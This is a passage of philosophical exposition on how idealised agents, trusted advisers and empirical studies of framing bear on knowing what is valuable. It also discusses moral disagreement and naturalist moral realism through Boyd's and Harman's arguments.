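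The model also weakens the connection between reasons and motives that Williams wanted to preserve. The angry player may have a reason to leave even though he feels no urge to and his ideal self, who isn't angry, wouldn't want to either. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends the model against objections from David Sobel and Robert Johnson. She argues that the advice depends so heavily on the actual agent's psychology that it can yield only reasons connected with that agent's motives.

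A less rational agent should therefore treat her faults as part of her circumstances and choose what works for someone who has them, rather than imitate a more rational agent. Suppose a calm and fully informed Ruth would tell her uncle the truth in a few gentle words, but the actual Ruth is in tears and would blurt it out. Her ideal self might want her to leave the room for ten minutes first, though it would not need to do so itself. But Ruth cannot consult this adviser, so she has to guess what it would want, using the same judgement she is trying to correct.

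### Would fully rational agents agree?

Suppose Ruth's ideal self would want her to tell the truth and Daniel's would want him to lie. Each would have advice, but the advice would conflict, and neither ranking would be correct for both. Smith introduced his extra condition to prevent this. He thought ordinary moral claims are about reasons that people have regardless of what they want. In *The Moral Problem* he therefore held that something is desirable only if every agent who is immune to reasoned criticism would want it as an end.

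Smith meant every *possible* agent. If everyone alive wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, they would agree, but only by accident. In a world where everyone wanted something else, different things would be desirable, and he thinks that would make morality arbitrary.

He expected rational agents to converge because of the way arguments in ethics work. Someone who comes to believe that a thing is desirable is under rational pressure to want it, so careful reasoners who come to agree about what is desirable will come to want the same things. He predicted this would happen as religious influence declined and people became better at critical thinking.

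Smith now thinks this argument fails, for a reason he takes from Kelly and McGrath. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's premises and reject them on what each thinks are good grounds. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who wants people to act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If ideal reasoners must agree, at least one of the two is not ideal, and presumably started from bad premises.

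Smith cannot call a premise bad for leading away from what is really desirable. On his theory, what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners agree on, so he has to identify the ideal reasoners first. In 1994 he tried to disqualify some reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not explain what counts as either without assuming which values were right.

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of things have their own standard of success. A parasite, for example, is a good one if it feeds well off its host. Smith thinks an agent is a good one if it is good at learning how to get what it wants and at doing what it has reason to do. An *ideal* agent does both robustly, meaning it would still have succeeded if things had gone somewhat differently.

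An agent's success is fragile because her desires may change, so that what she does now frustrates what she wants later, and because other agents may interfere with her. Both risks are smaller if agents have two further desires. The first is that everyone should have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity, unless that person is using it to interfere with others. Smith concludes that all ideal agents have both desires, and that everyone therefore has reasons to help others and leave them alone.

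A weak point in this argument is that, while an agent clearly does better when *others* want to help her and not to interfere, it is less clear why she would be a worse agent for lacking these desires towards them. Smith closes the gap by proposing that ideal agents live only among other ideal agents, but someone who doubted the original convergence claim may well reject that proposal. He also says that he has not shown his conception of an ideal agent to be the best one.

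Even if he is right, the convergence is limited. Ruth could say that a lie would interfere with her uncle's knowledge. Daniel could answer that a dying man will never use this knowledge to get anything he wants, but badly wants to believe that his son forgave him. Two ideal agents might share both of Smith's desires and still balance them differently.

### Comparing lives and presenting facts

Railton's theory requires a person's ideal self, A+, to compare all the lives that person could lead, though it does not require different people's ideal selves to agree. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that any self could make this comparison. A description of a life may not convey what it is like to live it, so A+ would presumably need first-hand experience. But if he lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how he experiences the later ones.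 Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person, whose experience depends partly on not having lived in many other ways, so someone who arrives with memories of city life cannot have it.

Perhaps A+ could forget each life before he began the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this would produce a reliable judge. The memories might overwhelm A+, and his verdict might depend on which of them happened to dominate. A+ might also regard the actual A with the dismay people might feel at the prospect of severe brain damage, and think A better off dead.

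Connie Rosati makes a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What a person can appreciate in a life depends on her character. Somebody who loves company, for example, would experience a solitary life differently from somebody who finds company exhausting. To appreciate every life from the inside, an ideal self would need traits that no one person could combine. If idealisation changed a person enough to overcome this limit, she would have less reason to accept the resulting self as an authority on *her* good.

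Railton anticipated some of this. He concedes that A+ may be unable to set aside his own desires when he considers A, and compares this to how asking people about their preferences tends to change the preferences they express. He concludes that we should be cautious in attributing interests to people, not that there are no facts about their interests. That is a good reply if A+'s own desires distort his view of A only slightly, but Sobel and Rosati think the distortion may be total.

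In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objects that a person can represent the same fact in words, pictures, diagrams or metaphors, and that her desires may differ depending on which she uses. Ruth might want to lie if she pictures her uncle's face as he hears that his son never forgave him, but want to be honest if she thinks of the same moment as one in which a man learns the truth about his own family. Neither representation leaves out a fact that the other contains. Brandt required information to be vivid, but many representations are vivid. If he chose the one that leads people to want what is really good for them, he would be relying on a standard of goodness that his definition was meant to supply.

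Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a problem about things that are good for a person in themselves. David is abroad and miserable. He feels like turning on the radio, although there is only dull news on it, and does not know that there is a music festival nearby. It seems that his ideal self would want him to go. Zhuang considers three possible explanations:

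- If the ideal David is relying on what David thinks good for himself, the account is circular.
- If he is relying on the fact that David already likes music, David's good depends on his present state of mind, and the account is no longer a realist one.
- If he is relying on the fact that a fully informed David would become a music lover, this may give the actual David, who feels nothing for music, no reason to go.

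Railton has answers to the last two objections. His realism requires a person's good to be independent of his opinions about what is good for him, but it can still depend on his tastes. Lonnie-Plus also takes account of Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so a similarly well-informed David would not send the actual David to a concert that would bore him. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because Railton has to explain what the ideal self is responding to when it wants something for its own sake.

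### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) attacks theories that make value depend on idealised responses. To find out the time, people trust someone with good eyesight and a good watch. These conditions are ideal because they make her more likely to be right about the time, which does not depend on what she thinks it is. A realist can defend calmness and full information in the same way. She can say that the squash player's anger blinds him to the value of sportsmanship, and that his calm self sees it.

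Someone who thinks that desires *create* value cannot say this, because if nothing has value until somebody wants it, there was nothing for the angry player to be blind to. It is then unclear why calm and informed desires should create value when angry and ignorant ones do not. Enoch suspects that philosophers who hold this view idealise desires only to avoid embarrassing results, such as that the man in Williams's example has a reason to drink petrol. He considers the reply that people in practice trust calm and informed judgements more, but thinks this practice makes most sense if they take themselves to be finding out about something independent.

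Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), defending the subjectivist view that a person's reasons come from her own concerns. On this view, it matters whether she favours an option for what it is actually like. The drinker favours gin, and he wants the petrol in his glass only because he has mistaken it for gin. To find out whether he favours *this* drink, we have to ask how he would respond to it if he understood what it was. The subjectivist can therefore require accurate information without supposing that petrol is bad independently of anyone's attitudes.

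Sobel's reply works well for the drinker and for Lonnie. It works less well for the squash player, who may fully understand what it is to hit a man in the face with a racket and still want to do it. It gives the subjectivist no obvious reason to prefer the player's calm desires to his angry ones. It also doesn't help with Ruth and Daniel, since both understand what telling the truth and lying would involve.

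### Choosing the idealisation

In a 2021 essay on idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the problems that remain once the agent knows all the facts. He had been inclined to think that idealised attitudes determine value, but he came to doubt that this view could provide an authoritative standard. His first worry is that the many ways of idealising a person may give different results. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. On the idealising view, she has reason to be selfish if her idealised self has read it. She would regard the change as brainwashing before reading the novel and as insight afterwards.

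The order in which she learns things may matter too. People pick up values from the people they happen to meet and the things they read, and a more ideal version of a person might do so as well. Railton noticed a similar problem with his suggestion that we work out A+'s desires by adding one belief at a time, since we often know how one new belief would change a person's desires. The order of these changes might make no difference in the end, but he called that a big "if".

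If an agent tries to settle the matter by using the idealisation she now prefers, her preferences about idealisation may conflict, or she may be mistaken about them, as she is about other things. If she instead uses the preferences she would have when idealised, she reasons in a circle, because she must already know how to idealise herself. Requiring her idealised self to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't help, since a brainwashed person may also be grateful to the people who brainwashed her.

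Carlsmith thinks idealisation can still be useful despite this. Most plausible idealised versions of a person may agree that it would be a mistake for her to torture cats, even if they disagree about much else. Their agreement would give her some guidance, and she could tolerate the remaining vagueness. Such guidance would probably not resolve a dispute like Ruth and Daniel's, where plausible idealised selves seem likely to differ.

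Carlsmith's last worry is that the theory makes agents too passive. Suppose an agent thinks she should do whatever she would choose if she were fully informed, and then she becomes fully informed. Now she should do whatever she would choose in her present situation, which gives her no further guidance, so she must simply choose. Carlsmith concludes that an agent has to create some of her values, and that her hypothetical selves are advisers she can overrule. When a friend worried that his idealised self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self.

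This may be the most honest position for someone who does not believe in independent values, though it loses much of what made idealisation attractive. Idealisation was meant to explain how an agent can be wrong about what to value, but Carlsmith accepts that a choice which creates a standard is in a sense infallible.

### Evidence and definition

Most of these objections concern the use of an ideal self to *define* value. An agent can also treat an ideal self's judgments as *evidence* of value, just as a good thermometer's readings are evidence of the temperature but don't determine it. Railton explains the difference with an example from physics. If a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, someone who knew all the relevant physics would estimate the chance at one in five. The physical facts explain her estimate, not the reverse.

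He says the same about Lonnie. The facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances give him an interest in drinking clear fluids, and they also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to. Lonnie-Plus's wants are therefore a reliable sign of what is good for Lonnie, but they do not make it good.

The comparison is imperfect because physicists can state the chance of decay without mentioning anyone's estimate. Railton may not be able to explain why facts about dehydration make the fluids *good* for Lonnie, rather than merely hydrating, without mentioning that a fully informed Lonnie would want them. If he cannot, the ideal self is still part of his definition.

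When an agent's possible ideal selves disagree, what she should conclude depends on whether she treats them as evidence of what is good for her or as defining it. If they are evidence, at least some of them are wrong. There may be no single answer to find if they define what is good for her. An agent who uses them as evidence also needs a reason to think that calm and informed people are better judges of value.

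Lonnie could get such a reason by experience. As Zhuang describes Railton's view, Lonnie might happen to drink clear fluids, feel better, and gradually come to want them whenever he feels unwell in the same way. He could then confirm that better-informed desires serve him better, without meeting Lonnie-Plus. Ruth and Daniel have no comparable test, because even if they watch how their uncle takes the answer, they disagree about how much his comfort should count against his knowing the truth.

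## The friend who says eating meat is wrong: relying on better judges

In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills described a woman called Eleanor, who has always liked meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a friend whose judgement she knows to be reliable instead of working out the answers herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Unlike Lonnie-Plus, the friend is someone Eleanor can talk to.

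Suppose the friend is right. Eleanor then has a true belief from a reliable source, which is also how she knows the date of a battle or the rules about income tax. On most accounts of knowledge, she now knows that eating meat is wrong.

Eleanor still can't say why eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks that moral understanding consists of several abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* lists these as giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. Eleanor has gained none of them. If someone offers her oysters, or venison from a deer that a car has killed, she can't tell whether her friend's verdict covers them, because she doesn't know whether her friend was thinking of the animals' pain, their deaths or the damage that farming does to the climate.

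### Taking someone's word for it

Many philosophers find Eleanor's deference troubling, though they would not mind if she deferred to an accountant about tax. Hills (2013) surveys possible explanations in *Moral Testimony*. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or perhaps one person cannot pass it to another by simply stating it. Or perhaps Eleanor should be trying to understand the matter and to use that understanding when she judges. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this last explanation with Kant's idea that a person should act *because of* her duty and not merely in line with it. If Eleanor turns down a steak only because her friend told her to, she is not responding to whatever makes eating it wrong.

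Other critics point out that testimony can change Eleanor's beliefs without changing her feelings, so she may believe that eating meat is wrong and still feel no discomfort when she sees a butcher's window. Others worry about her virtue or her autonomy. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects all these explanations but agrees that a moderate suspicion of moral testimony is justified.

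The main argument for deference is that Eleanor may do worse without it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that understanding is better than knowledge alone but denies that Eleanor would gain understanding by ignoring a reliable friend. This seems right, because if she ignores her friend and then reasons badly, she will have neither. She could instead accept her friend's verdict now and look for the reasons later. Eleanor also likes meat, which gives her a motive to decide that eating it is permissible, and a friend who doesn't care for it may see the question more clearly.

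*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* defends the view that testimony can pass on understanding when speaker and hearer work together. Eleanor's friend might, for example, explain her reasons and answer questions until Eleanor can apply those reasons to the oysters herself. But the more Eleanor assesses the reasons, the less she relies on her friend's authority.

A verdict alone is of limited use to someone looking for the correct criteria of value. Eleanor's friend could also give her a criterion, such as "causing unnecessary suffering is always wrong." Eleanor could then work out some answers for herself, but she would be taking the criterion on trust and could not say what made it correct.

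Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realism* (2011) that the unease about Eleanor is hard for moral realists to explain. If there are deep moral facts that aren't obvious, some people are probably better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer. Someone who thinks moral claims only express feelings can explain the oddness more easily, because on that view the friend has no fact to report.

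*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that various non-realists face the same puzzle, and Street's constructivist seems to be one of them. If Eleanor's reasons depend on what her own judgements imply, a friend who reasons well could tell her what they imply, much as an accountant can tell her what her receipts add up to. But the constructivist has one extra reason to be cautious, because a friend with different values might judge her own reasons very well and Eleanor's poorly.

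A realist may reply that moral experts exist but are hard to identify. Hills stipulates that Eleanor knows her friend is reliable, but in real life Eleanor would have to find that out.

### Checking a judge's record

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by taking the days on which she gave an 80% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. This takes no skill in meteorology, because people can see rain without knowing how to predict it. McGrath's calibration problem is that moral judges have no comparable record. To find out how often her friend has been right, Eleanor must decide which of her friend's past verdicts were correct. That requires the moral judgement she was hoping to improve on, so she faces the problem of the criterion again, this time in assessing a person rather than a method.

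Eleanor can badly underrate her friend if she marks her friend's answers against her own. Suppose Eleanor is right about 70% of yes-or-no moral questions and her friend about 90%, and they make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 63% of questions and both wrong on 3%, so they will agree on 66%, and the friend will appear to be right only that often. Someone who shared all of Eleanor's opinions, including the mistaken ones, would score 100%. If Eleanor were right only 40% of the time, a perfect judge would score 40%, which is less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

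Consulting more people helps, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose Omar is a third judge who is as reliable as Eleanor and whose mistakes are also independent. The friend will agree with each of them on 66% of questions, while Eleanor and Omar will agree with each other on 58%. A statistician could work out from these figures that the friend is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, without knowing any of the correct answers. But the figures would be the same if the friend were right 10% of the time and the other two 30%, so the statistician has to assume that the judges are right more often than not. She must also assume that their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for people who grew up in the same society. Many slaveholders' neighbours, for example, would have agreed with them about slavery.

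Eleanor can still check some things without first deciding whether eating meat is wrong. She can find out whether her friend knows how farmers keep pigs and what biologists believe pigs can feel. She can ask whether her friend has a stake in the answer, as a cattle farmer would. She can also see whether her friend can answer objections and gives the same verdict when the same case is described differently.

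Some philosophers would also check how people's lives went after they followed an adviser's moral advice. This might expose a guru whose followers all end up miserable. But someone has to decide which changes in a life are improvements, and in Eleanor's case the lives most affected are the animals'.

These checks rule out bad judges better than they identify good ones. The calm, well-informed believer in random killing whom Kelly and McGrath describe could pass most of them.

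The same difficulty affects people who rely on their own judgement. If an equally thoughtful person disagrees with Eleanor, she needs some reason to think that she is the one who is right. Sherman (2014) challenges McGrath's treatment of such disputes in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. As the title suggests, an obvious reason would be that one side has an epistemic advantage that has nothing to do with its conclusion. For example, somebody who has worked in a slaughterhouse knows things about meat that most diners do not. Ruth and Daniel, though, have no obvious advantage over each other.

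### Do trained judges do better?

Moral philosophers might seem to have such an advantage, since they spend years learning to spot inconsistencies and think about difficult cases. According to a global survey of philosophers, *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training contributes to it. Most accept that philosophers are better at *analysing* moral problems, but they are more divided on whether philosophers are better at *judging* them.

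Experimenters can test whether philosophers' moral judgements change with things that should make no difference, such as the order in which the philosophers read two cases, even though there are no known correct answers to check those judgements against.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, ran this test on professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. They used trolley cases and two other kinds of scenario. In one, two people do the same thing, such as driving drunk, but only one kills somebody. In the other, someone either snatches a life preserver from a drowning person or fails to offer his own. The order of the cases influenced all three groups to a similar degree.

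The order of the cases also influenced the philosophers' principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had read the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the other cases first.

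Perhaps those philosophers answered carelessly, or specialised in something other than ethics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested these explanations on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read *Switch*, a version of the bystander's choice with a runaway boxcar. They also read either *Push*, a version of the footbridge case, or *Drop*, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

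The participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Since 4 was neutral, the average judgment went from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of Push and Drop changed much less. As a result, 24% of those who read Switch before Push rated the two acts equally, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%.

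Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. It also influenced philosophers who said they had expertise on trolley problems, or had held a stable opinion about them, no less than it did others. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

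The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others how many would "die", although the numbers were equivalent. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved and 79% when they read about people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

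One earlier result did not hold up in 2015, when the order of the cases made no clear difference to how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% and 62%). So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' judgements about these cases, but only mixed evidence that it then affects the principles they endorse.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, looked for a wider range of biases. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. In one, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that diverts it towards a fisherman. Some participants read that the swimmers would be saved as a result, and others that the fisherman would be killed.

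The five framings together influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a strict test, framing clearly influenced the philosophers only in the disease scenario, whereas it also influenced laypeople in the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for philosophers in some cases. The evidence for it is fragile, since Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would lose its significance if they corrected for having tested several effects. They add that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which biases philosophers would escape.

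Eleanor could still learn something from a philosopher. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention earlier research in which philosophers did unusually well on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. So a philosopher may be a good person to ask for the strongest arguments about eating meat, even if her verdict on a difficult case is no steadier than anyone else's.

### How often judgements change

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to be justified unless other beliefs support them. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that their reliability depends on how often framing changes a judgement. In one experiment she discusses, a man lies about a car's defects to sell it. Of the participants who first read that the buyer was a stranger, 88% thought it worse to tell the lie to a friend, compared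 with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined 22% of these judgements and made no difference to the other 78%.

She made the same calculation for other published experiments and found that, on average, about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. She tentatively suggests that this is enough to give an intuition some initial justification. She also expects people's judgements to be steadier about everyday matters on which they have strong views than about strange dilemmas.

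McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object to her inference. The experiments mostly compared two groups of people, which shows only the net change. If reversing the order moved 30% of people one way and 8% the other, the groups would differ by 22 points even though 38% of people had changed their answer. The 80% figure is therefore nearer to a maximum than an estimate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for the same reason that researchers need to test the same people under both framings.

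McDonald and colleagues also combined the results of 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive wording, such as lives saved, with negative wording, such as lives lost. The average effect was half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call medium. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and when McDonald and colleagues corrected for this, the effect fell to 0.22 of a standard deviation, which is small but not zero. Knobe (2025) argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that framing effects have held up better than some other effects that psychologists once grouped with them.

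Framing may also alter how strongly a person holds an intuition, even when it leaves her verdict unchanged, as Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?*. This would affect anyone using reflective equilibrium who chooses to give up the judgements she is least sure of.

People can give different answers when asked the same moral question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people recruited online about six dilemmas in which one person could die to save five, then asked them again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% switched sides on whether the agent should act.

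To find out whether these people had good reasons to change their minds, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked about the dilemmas a third time. Those who had changed an answer were more likely than others to change it again. Someone persuaded by a good argument would probably have kept her new view. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any of the dilemmas because they had thought about it more or discussed it.

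### Stability and truth

If someone says that an agent should act, and a week later says of the same case that he should not, at least one of her answers is wrong. The 14% of reversals therefore mean that at least 7% of the answers were mistaken. The true share may be higher, because stable answers may be wrong too; a slaveholder might have given the same wrong answer about slavery every week of his life.

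Demaree-Cotton describes judgements that stay the same under different framings 80% of the time as about 80% reliable, but this doesn't show that 80% of them are true. If 20% of judgements change with the framing, at least 10% of the answers across the two framings must be wrong. The share could be far higher, because most of the stable judgements could be wrong too. Her weaker claim, that framing effects don't *show* intuitions to be too unreliable to trust, is better supported.

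Unstable intuitions are a problem for constructivists as well. Horvath makes this point in reply to a reader who thought that intuitions are useful only for revealing our commitments. If the order in which a person considers two cases changes what she says about them, she may misread her own commitments. Both realists and constructivists should therefore want the consistency that Eleanor checks for in her friend, though only a constructivist could hope that enough of it would make the friend's views correct.

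### Disagreement that better information might not remove

If better judges tended to agree, Eleanor could look for views that well-informed, careful people converge on. Smith expected fully rational agents to converge. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias doubt that they would in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), drawing partly on studies of honour by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett.

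White men in the American South committed more murders arising from arguments than white men in the North. Cohen and Nisbett proposed that this was because the South had a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult with force or lose his standing. They traced this culture to settlers who had lived by herding. Thieves can drive off a herd in a night, and where the law is weak, a herder may need a reputation for violence to deter them.

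In one study, employers across the country received letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In some letters, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to fight. In others, he had stolen cars because he needed money. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

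In another study, an accomplice of the experimenters bumped into male students at the University of Michigan and called them an offensive name. Among the students he insulted, cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by 79% in southerners and 33% in northerners. Among students he did not insult, it rose by 42% in southerners and 39% in northerners.

Doris and Plakias consider the usual ways of explaining away a moral disagreement, such as ignorance of the facts, self-interest and faulty reasoning. None of them obviously applies to the employers, who read the same letters and had no stake in the fight. Doris and Plakias conclude that some moral disagreements would probably persist even among people judging in ideal conditions.

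A realist has several replies. An employer may sympathise with the applicant and still think he did wrong. Northerners and southerners may therefore agree that the killing was impermissible and disagree only about how far to excuse it. They may also disagree about facts after all. If southerners believe that a man who ignores one insult invites worse attacks, they could share the northerners' principles about self-defence and apply them differently. The hormone measurements also don't show what the students would have thought of violence once they had calmed down.

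These replies make the honour studies much weaker evidence of a disagreement about basic values. But they don't show that the two groups would agree if each knew everything relevant and reasoned well. Nobody has tested that, and Smith's prediction of convergence is no better supported. If the disagreement lasted, one side could still be wrong, as a realist would insist, but Eleanor could not trust a view merely because careful people held it.

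Philosophers disagree about realism itself. In the latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and David Chalmers conducted in 2020, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, about 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. On Eleanor's question, about 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, and about 45% thought it was not.

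## Water and H2O: moral discovery as scientific discovery

Naturalist realism was the most popular of the detailed positions in that survey, and its defenders often compare finding out what goodness is to finding out what water is. In 1700 people could ask for water, boil it and tell it from gin, but nobody knew that it contained hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists discovered this by experiment in the 1780s, and the word "water" still referred to the same substance afterwards. A farmer in 1700 who said that his well had run out of water was talking about H2O, though he didn't know it.

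If "good" works the same way, people may have used it competently for thousands of years without knowing what goodness is. Ruth and Daniel could both fully understand the word and still need something like chemistry to find out which of their rankings is better.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness could not be a natural property. Suppose a naturalist proposes that goodness is pleasantness. As *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains the argument, any competent speaker will answer yes to "Is a bachelor an unmarried man?", because the answer follows from what the words mean. But she can understand "good" and "pleasant" and still wonder whether what is pleasant is good. The question is *open*, so the two words do not have the same meaning.

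Moore thought he could repeat this for any natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* uses the example of doing the most for human welfare. Someone can grant that a policy does this and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore concluded that goodness is a property of its own, which we come to know much as we come to know yellow, by encountering things that have it.

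Naturalists answer that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. If someone had described H2O to the farmer, he could have wondered whether it was the stuff in his well without misunderstanding either term. *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) gives the example of the morning star and the evening star, which astronomers had to discover were one object. Moore's argument shows that "good" and "pleasant" express different concepts, but those concepts might still refer to one property. This is a good answer to Moore, but it shows only that goodness *could* be a natural property. A naturalist still has to say which property it is and how "good" came to refer to it.

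### How a word can refer to something nobody understands

The best-known attempt to do this is Boyd's (1988) *How to Be a Moral Realist*. The farmer's idea of water did not include molecules, so something other than a definition in his head must have connected his word to H2O. Boyd thinks the connection is causal. Roughly, a term refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind.

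People can recognise water in easy cases, teach one another facts about it, and defer to those who know more. Because H2O is what they drink, boil and test, the way it behaves leads them to correct some of their mistakes. When these conditions hold, Boyd says that H2O *regulates* their use of the word "water".

Regulation can be very imperfect. Newtonian physicists referred to mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Biologists before Darwin referred to species, although most of them thought God had planned each one. In the same way, people might refer to goodness while believing false things about it, for example that it depends on God's will.

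Boyd compares goodness to health and does not expect it to have a simple formula like water's. The features of a healthy person, such as energy, sound sleep and resistance to infection, tend to occur together, partly because each supports the others and partly because processes in the body maintain them all. Boyd calls such a group a *homeostatic property cluster*. Doctors have to find out by research which features and processes belong to it, and the results can be surprising. Sometimes there is no fact about which of two patients is healthier, and a rule that forced an answer would be arbitrary.

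Boyd's account of moral goodness has the same structure. People have important needs, including physical ones and probably also needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. In moderation, the things that satisfy these needs support one another. Social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy, rules of courtesy and access to education help keep them together. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens the arrangements that keep them together. Boyd means the needs of people generally, not just what benefits each person individually.

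The goods can conflict, as speed, comfort and economy do in a car. A good engineer balances these and also looks for technical advances that allow more of each. Boyd thinks good moral practice is similar. He presents this account as one plausible moral theory among several and does not claim to have proved it. He aims to show that moral realism is defensible, and he thinks supporters of rival theories could defend realism in much the same way.

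### Learning from experience

On this account, people improve their moral beliefs by something like reflective equilibrium. Boyd thinks scientists do this too. Chemists use the theories they already accept to design instruments and judge evidence, and revise those theories in light of the results. This works only because some of the early theories were close enough to the truth. Seventeenth-century chemists who believed in tiny "corpuscles" were wrong about almost everything else, but they were right that stable particles determine how substances behave, and later chemists could build on that.

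Ethics would therefore need some roughly true starting beliefs and something to play the part of observation. For Boyd, the second is simply "Observation". If goodness depends on human needs, people can observe it when they notice what makes them miserable, sympathise with others or study how societies work. He also thinks people have long known enough about their own needs to supply the starting beliefs, which is unsurprising given evolution.

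The experiments are mostly political and social, and nobody designs them as experiments. Boyd thinks people could not have understood what democracy does for human life before the first limited democracies existed. He says they needed that experience to see how morally peculiar slavery was.

This is a better answer to Brandt's charge that reflective equilibrium reshuffles prejudices than most of the method's defenders can give, because it adds a source of correction outside the agent's existing judgements. But the correction works only for an agent who already treats human needs as relevant. Kelly and McGrath's believer in random killing could observe every detail of his victims' suffering and count none of it as evidence against his view.

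Boyd's partial reply is that people normally find out how others are faring through sympathy, which also makes them care. Someone indifferent to moral facts therefore probably lacks sympathy, and so is probably worse at perceiving those facts. But Boyd admits that a con artist might read people accurately without sympathising with them, and that a thinking being could understand everything about moral goodness and have no reason to act on it. On Boyd's view, a better-informed agent would be better placed to discover what is good but might not want it, whereas Smith's ideal agents must want what is desirable.

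### The burning cat and the vapour trail

Boyd's proposal that people *observe* goodness requires moral facts to have effects on them. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman doubted that they do. He imagined you coming round a corner and seeing some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You seem to see immediately that this is wrong, without having to work it out. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think, just as quickly, "there goes a proton".

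Both judgements depend on training and background beliefs, but Harman thought they differed in what explains them. We have to mention the proton that made the trail to explain why the physicist saw it, but we can explain why you thought the children were doing wrong by mentioning only what they did and the moral outlook you grew up with. It seems to make no difference whether the act *was* wrong, so your judgement seems to be no evidence that it was.

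Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people often use moral facts to explain things. For example, Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did, which in turn explains why we think he was depraved. Sturgeon also gave the example of Woodworth, a naval officer who was supposed to help rescue the Donner Party, a group of emigrants trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Woodworth did very little, and a historian explained this by concluding that he was simply no good.

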